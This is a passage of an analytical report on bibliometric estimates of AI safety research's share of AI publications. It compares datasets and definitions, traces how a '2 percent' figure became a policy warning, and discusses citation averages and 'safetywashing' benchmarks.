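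The conference data fit this pattern. Agent foundations, the most theoretical of Silva and Oduro's subdomain groups, fell from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers rose from six to eight, but the total number of safety papers grew far faster. Silva and Oduro describe the group as having almost disappeared. Arb lists ten outputs on agent foundations for a single year and puts several related agendas, such as the study of how minds form concepts, under separate headings. Many of the entries are forum posts. Someone relying on conference data would think this research had been abandoned, when much of it appeared outside conferences.

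Riedel and Deibel's figures show that leaving out web content can even reverse a trend. They counted technical safety research in 2019 and 2020 in three ways:

| What they counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Most of the fall in papers was in conference papers, so a study limited to conferences would have shown the field declining. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall. Conference papers on forecasting and governance rose in the same year, which is some evidence against the pandemic as the cause. New papers also take time to appear on the organisations' own lists, which would make the 2020 count too low. The rise in the bottom row isn't solid evidence of growth either, because Riedel and Deibel added blog posts haphazardly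 and a typical post contains less research than a typical paper.

### Papers and people

Arb also guessed how many people work on many of its agendas, in full-time equivalents. The ranges are wide but enough to test whether the number of publications reflects the amount of work.

| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100 or more |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
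| Deception evaluations | 13 | 30–80 |
| Scheming evaluations | 7 | 30–60 |
| Evaluations of weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 10–50 |
| Safeguards | 6 | 100 or more |

Red-teaming and safeguards have similar estimated staff numbers, but red-teaming has more than nine times as many outputs. One possible reason is that companies build most safeguards for their own products and gain little from publishing the details, while a successful attack on someone else's model is easy to write up as a paper. Scheming evaluations have a third as many outputs as control, but more people may well work on them.

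The estimates show that publication habits can make a subject look several times larger or smaller, a difference as large as the gap between the Tracker's count and Silva and Oduro's. They can't show what fraction of all safety staff work on catastrophic risk, because many agendas overlap and some have no estimate.

### What hand-picked collections get wrong

Collections assembled by specialists avoid some of these problems, but they make catastrophic risk look more central to AI safety than it is in the wider literature. The three described here differ in size and purpose, and none is a random sample.

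| Collection | Period | Size | What got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel | Mainly 2016–2020 | About 930 items | Research motivated by the safety of transformative AI |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to 2022 | 707 preprints, 2,138 forum posts and other material | Alignment research chosen by hand |
| Arb | November 2024 to November 2025 | 700 to 800 links | Technical work against unintended harm from future AI |

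The bias is clearest in Riedel and Deibel's database. They excluded any paper that would probably have existed without concern about transformative AI, so nearly every paper in the database reflects that concern. Using the database to show that safety researchers concentrate on risks from transformative AI would be circular.

Riedel and Deibel's choice of organisations narrows their database further. About 360 of its items are papers, books and reports from 17 organisations interested in the subject, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Riedel and Deibel asked these organisations to fill in missing papers, and almost all replied. A paper by an academic with the same worries but no link to any of the 17 could get into the database only if Riedel and Deibel found it in a review article or elsewhere in the literature. They left such papers out of most of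 their analysis because their search for them was so uneven.

Arb's search also favoured known AI safety researchers. Arb collected every paper by about 120 of them, whatever words the papers used, and every post on the Alignment Forum. It collected other researchers' preprints only if the title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". The search could therefore miss a paper about "reward functions" by someone outside the group. Arb warns that leaving out a paper or a person is not strong evidence that they are irrelevant.

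Its totals can also overstate the number of works, because the same work can appear under several agendas and the red-teaming list includes at least two works twice. The entries for control, scheming, deception and weapons add up to 48, or 6 to 7 percent of the links, but the number of separate works is lower.

Hand-picked collections also go out of date quickly. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that explains AI safety to the public, now maintain the software that gathers Kirchner and colleagues' dataset. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* has been using that dataset as a starting point for adding forum posts and blogs to a newer database. Reusing the dataset is convenient, but a 2022 choice about which sites to include can carry over into later collections that seem independent.

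Comparing the two kinds of list could give a better estimate. Arb and the Tracker have both published their data, so someone could check how many of the 2025 papers on control or scheming in Arb's review also appear in the Tracker, and under which subdomain. Papers missing from the Tracker would suggest a gap in conference coverage, while papers it labels "red-teaming" or "interpretability" would suggest that its subdomain rules explain the difference. If most were missing, the 4.3 percent would reflect where people publish more than what they study.

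## Why estimates of the safety share differ and what a small share shows

The main estimates of safety's share of AI research run from 0.8 to 8.3 percent.

| Count | Safety papers | All papers | Years | Share | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | 15,197 | over 1.9 million | to about 2021 | 0.8% | Clusters on robustness, interpretability or reward learning |
| ETO, first count | about 30,000 | about 1.2 million | 2017–2022 | about 2% | A very broad range, including bias and testing |
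| ETO, latest count | about 56,000 | about 1.84 million | 2019–2024 | about 3% | The same |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2,874 | 102,329 | 2020–2025 | 2.8% | Papers that matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 69,290 | 2020–2025 | 3.1% | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |
| The same, latest year | 1,282 | 20,160 | 2025 | 6.4% | The same |
| The Tracker | 2,328 | 55,794 | 2019–2026 | 4.2% | Much the same as Silva and Oduro |
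| The same, latest year | 999 | 11,979 | 2026 | 8.3% | The same |

In the table, the conference counts by Silva and Oduro and the Tracker show a larger share of safety research than ETO's, despite their narrower definitions, because they include later years. Among 34,617 papers from 2020 to 2023, Silva and Oduro found 320 on safety, or 0.9 percent. The Tracker's share for 2019 to 2023 was also 0.9 percent, less than half of ETO's figure for 2018 to 2023. In 2024 and 2025 together, Silva and Oduro's share was 5.4 percent.

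Toner and Acharya's figure is low partly because they searched for only three areas and left out safety papers in other clusters. But about 2,500 of their 15,197 papers were not relevant to safety, and excluding those would lower the share to 0.7 percent. Their total for AI research is also rough, because it includes every paper in clusters that are mostly about AI and leaves out AI papers in other clusters.

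Roytburg and Miller's estimate of 2.8 percent excludes 609 papers that matched both safety and ethics keywords. Including them raises the share to 3.4 percent. The data also lack the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, and safety's share was rising quickly that year.

A more selective corpus can raise the share further. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them, or 12.5 percent, as safety and reliability research.

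### One corpus, four answers

An invented example shows how the definition of safety and the choice of corpus separately affect the estimate. Suppose 1,000 AI papers appear in a year, 100 of them at top conferences. A narrow definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing the most capable models, and ten papers meet it, six of them at top conferences. A broad definition also includes work on attacks on image classifiers, social bias and the testing of ordinary AI products, which adds another 30 papers, six of them at top conferences.

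| | All 1,000 papers | The 100 at top conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | 10 (1%) | 6 (6%) |
| Broad definition | 40 (4%) | 12 (12%) |

Estimates of the safety share of the same year's research range from 1 to 12 percent. Broadening the definition quadruples the share in the full corpus but only doubles it at top conferences, because most of the added papers appeared elsewhere. There is therefore no fixed factor for converting a narrow count into a broad one.

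The narrow count at top conferences (6 percent) is also higher than the broad count of all papers (4 percent), so a higher share does not necessarily mean a looser definition.

### When the trend is sound

A method can miscount a field's papers and still measure the field's growth correctly. Suppose it finds half of all safety papers every year and includes no others. If the true number rises from 20 to 40, the count rises from 10 to 20, so both double. But if the method finds half of the papers in the first year and three-quarters in the second, the count triples, from 10 to 30.

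False matches can make growth look smaller than it is. If the number of safety papers rises from 20 to 40 a year, a method that finds all of them but also picks up ten unrelated papers each year will count 30 and then 50. That is growth of 67 percent, when the true figure is 100 percent.

Trends also differ depending on whether they describe the number of safety papers or their share. The number of safety papers Silva and Oduro counted increased 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the share increased only 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size.

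ETO, Silva and Oduro, and the Tracker all found that safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. They used different definitions, and ETO also used a very different corpus, so this result is more dependable than any single estimate of the share.

The exact rate is less certain, because a fixed definition can give a misleading trend when the subject changes. Suppose ten papers a year in the invented corpus are about attacking AI systems. At first, eight are about attacks on image classifiers and two are about attacks on chatbots. A few years later the numbers are reversed. If the definition includes only attacks on chatbots, the share of the corpus it covers rises from 0.2 to 0.8 percent, but if it includes all attacks, the share stays the same. Silva and Oduro's rules are roughly like the first definition.

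When a safety technique becomes routine, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, counts that always include it will show rapid growth in safety research, much of it from papers with no safety aim. Publishing the trend for each topic, under both a narrow and a broad definition, would show how much of the growth comes from techniques becoming routine.

### How 2 percent became a warning

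The Emerging Technology Observatory presented its estimate as a sign that safety gets little attention. It called safety research "a drop in the bucket" of AI research in its first analysis and used the phrase again in the title of its next update.

Semafor, which had the first report, wrote that there seemed to be more talk about safety than hard data, and that the low share raised questions about public and private priorities. But it added that the definition was broad and that some safety research is never published. It also disclosed that CSET, which runs ETO, had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent supporter of AI safety.

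Later versions of the figure were less exact. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) also gave it as "less than 2%", though ETO's rounded totals give 2.5 percent. The article described safety as a tiny part of the industry's research focus, but ETO's data cover universities as well as companies.

The estimate then reached policymakers. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. They cited Toner and Acharya's CSET brief and ETO's Almanac, but neither gives that range. ETO's figure of 2 percent is in the middle of it, and the brief's figure is below it. The range may have been meant to allow for error, but the paper doesn't explain it. Acharya co-wrote both the brief and the paper, so the change probably wasn't a misreading.

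*Science* published the final version on May 20, 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety. A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), used the range as evidence that safety research was "seriously lacking", turning a rough measurement into a judgement about how much research there should be.

Bengio and colleagues also used the 1 to 3 percent share of publications as evidence that humanity puts far more resources into making AI powerful than into making it safe. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. These two figures don't show that safety needs to grow more than tenfold, because a share of publications can't be compared directly with a share of spending.

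### From a small share to neglect

A small share shows neglect only if the definition of safety research fits the problem, paper counts reflect effort, the right share is larger, and more research would reduce the risk. There is some reason to believe each of these assumptions.

ETO's broad definition can strengthen the case that safety research is neglected. If safety makes up only 2 or 3 percent of AI research even when defined this broadly, research on any particular danger must make up less. The definition also suits Bengio and colleagues' purposes fairly well, because their list of research needs includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias as well as tests for dangerous abilities.

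This reasoning fails if a lot of relevant work doesn't look like safety research. Semafor notes that technology companies would say safety is built into everything they do. Toney and Probasco found a wide spread of terms such as "safety" and "robustness", which is consistent with this. A large total can also hide a neglected problem. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that appear after release, such as bias, have received less attention.

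Even when companies keep some research secret, safety's share of published papers can match its share of research effort, provided they publish the same fraction of their safety and capability work. But the fractions may differ. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes five of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects. Safety would make up 36 percent of its papers but only 10 percent of its projects. Semafor reports that large companies have kept more of their breakthroughs private since ChatGPT's release, which could raise safety's published share in this way. Keeping safeguards secret would lower it.

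Projects also differ in cost. Training a large model can cost far more than a typical interpretability study, yet each may produce one paper. Safety's share of spending could therefore be much lower than its share of papers. Gillian Hadfield, one of Bengio's co-authors, says in the press release that AI companies spend far less on safety than on making their systems more capable. Testing this claim would require budget figures, because publication counts don't measure spending.

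The assumption that the share should be larger is the hardest to support. Bengio and colleagues argue that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early, and that many safety problems won't go away as models improve. These are good reasons to want more safety research, but they don't show how large the share should be. The paper describes a third of research budgets as comparable to spending on capabilities, without calculating how much work the problems need.

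Other subfields' shares of AI research don't provide a target for the safety share either. The Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that computer vision made up 32 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022, robotics 15 percent and natural-language processing 11 percent, but these figures reflect what researchers chose to study, not how much research each subject needed.

Using all AI research as the denominator makes the problem worse. Suppose that, of the 1,000 invented papers, 10 meet the narrow definition of safety, 100 try to make general-purpose models more capable, and 890 do other things, such as using AI to monitor crops. The safety share is 1 percent, but there is one safety paper for every ten capability papers. If the number of other papers doubled, the safety share would fall to about 0.5 percent, but the ratio of safety to capability papers would stay the same. For someone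 worried about powerful general-purpose models, that ratio is more useful than the safety share.

Absolute numbers can also make the research look plentiful. Semafor describes an argument from effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, that 30,000 safety papers is a lot for such a new technology. The argument rests on a comparison with the number of papers on car safety published before the Model T. That comparison is weak because many of the AI papers could address the same few problems, and AI may be more dangerous than cars.

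Publishing more papers might not reduce the risk even if safety needs more research, but *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that it would. Early research lets engineers build safety into a system while designing it, which can lower costs and reduce the temptation to take shortcuts. Regulators can also set higher standards if researchers have already found practical ways to meet them.

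Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, saying that more research may reduce risks but that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. The writer Tamlyn Hunt, quoted in Semafor, goes further and argues that nobody can reliably control a superintelligent system, so the only safe course is to pause development. Another worry is that safety research will give companies the confidence to release systems they would otherwise have held back. That depends on what the research finds and how companies use it, which a count of papers can't measure.

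### Why citation averages mislead

Safety papers seem to attract a lot of attention for their number. They made up about 2 percent of ETO's AI articles for 2018 to 2023 but averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, so they received about 3.5 percent of the citations (2 × 28 ÷ 16 = 3.5).

This doesn't mean that a typical safety article gets more citations than a typical AI article. A few famous papers can raise an average a great deal:

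| | Citations of ten invented papers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nine with 5 each, one with 235 | 28 | 5 |
| All AI | Ten with 16 each | 16 | 16 |

The averages match ETO's, but nine of the ten safety papers have fewer citations than any paper in the other group. Citations to real AI papers are also uneven, so the comparison depends on which group has more extreme outliers. Safety has some very highly cited papers, such as the 2015 paper on adversarial examples, whose 6,000 citations would raise the average of Toner and Acharya's largest cluster by about 1.4. That paper is too old to be in ETO's data, but newer papers with similarly high counts could have the same effect.

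Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and safety papers tend to be newer because the field has grown faster. This should lower safety's average citation count, so age alone can't explain its lead.

The age of the papers may help explain why safety research's citation lead shrank. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's first count, for 2017 to 2022, the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI as a whole. The next count dropped 2017 and added 2023, a year in which the observatory recorded an especially large jump in safety research. Many of the added papers had little time to gather citations, while the average for AI as a whole stayed at 16. Changes to the underlying records may also have contributed, so the drop is not good evidence that safety research became less influential.

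A fairer test would be to take the most cited tenth of all AI articles from each year and calculate what share are about safety. ETO adjusts for age by ranking safety articles within each publication year, but it ranks them only against one another.

### Does the label change what people count?

If calling a paper "safety research" brings prestige or funding, authors may use the label for work they would have done anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) warns of a related problem, safetywashing, which it defines as presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve a system's safety more than its other properties. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a "safety" test, and announce progress on safety.

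To see which tests allow this, Ren and colleagues compared safety scores with general ability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This single score captured about 71 percent of the variation.
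3. They measured how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight, through questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
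| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four safety tests ranked models much as another capability test would. Those four results suggest that some safety problems may shrink as models improve, without special effort. The results for the last two tests support Bengio and colleagues' claim that some safety problems don't disappear as models improve.

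A test with a high correlation can still be useful. The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy across chat models, but Ren and colleagues note that it may still be a fair way to compare two methods of correcting the same model's confidence. The models they tested are now old, so the exact correlations may have changed.

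These results matter for the counts because alignment training and scalable oversight make up 27 percent of the Tracker's safety papers. If half of the papers in those two groups mainly made models more capable, removing that half would reduce the Tracker's safety share from 4.2 to 3.6 percent. The figure of one half is an assumption, since Ren and colleagues studied tests, not the aims of individual papers.

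They also did not show that authors choose the safety label for its prestige. The growing use of words such as "robustness" and "safety" in papers on adversarial attacks could reflect agreement on what to call the problem rather than fashion.

Silva and Oduro's data offer some indirect evidence against superficial labelling. If authors were adding a line about safety to unrelated work, the proportion of papers that treat safety as a side note should have risen, but it seems to have fallen. The figures imply that safety was a main goal of only about a quarter of the papers that passed the first screen in 2020, compared with roughly four-fifths in 2025. However, authors who want the label might well put safety at the center of the abstract, and the language model read only titles and abstracts.

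A better test would be to remove words such as "safety" and "alignment" from a sample of papers and have experts judge only the methods and results. If the experts classified a growing proportion of the safety papers as ordinary capability research, relabelling would probably explain some of the growth.
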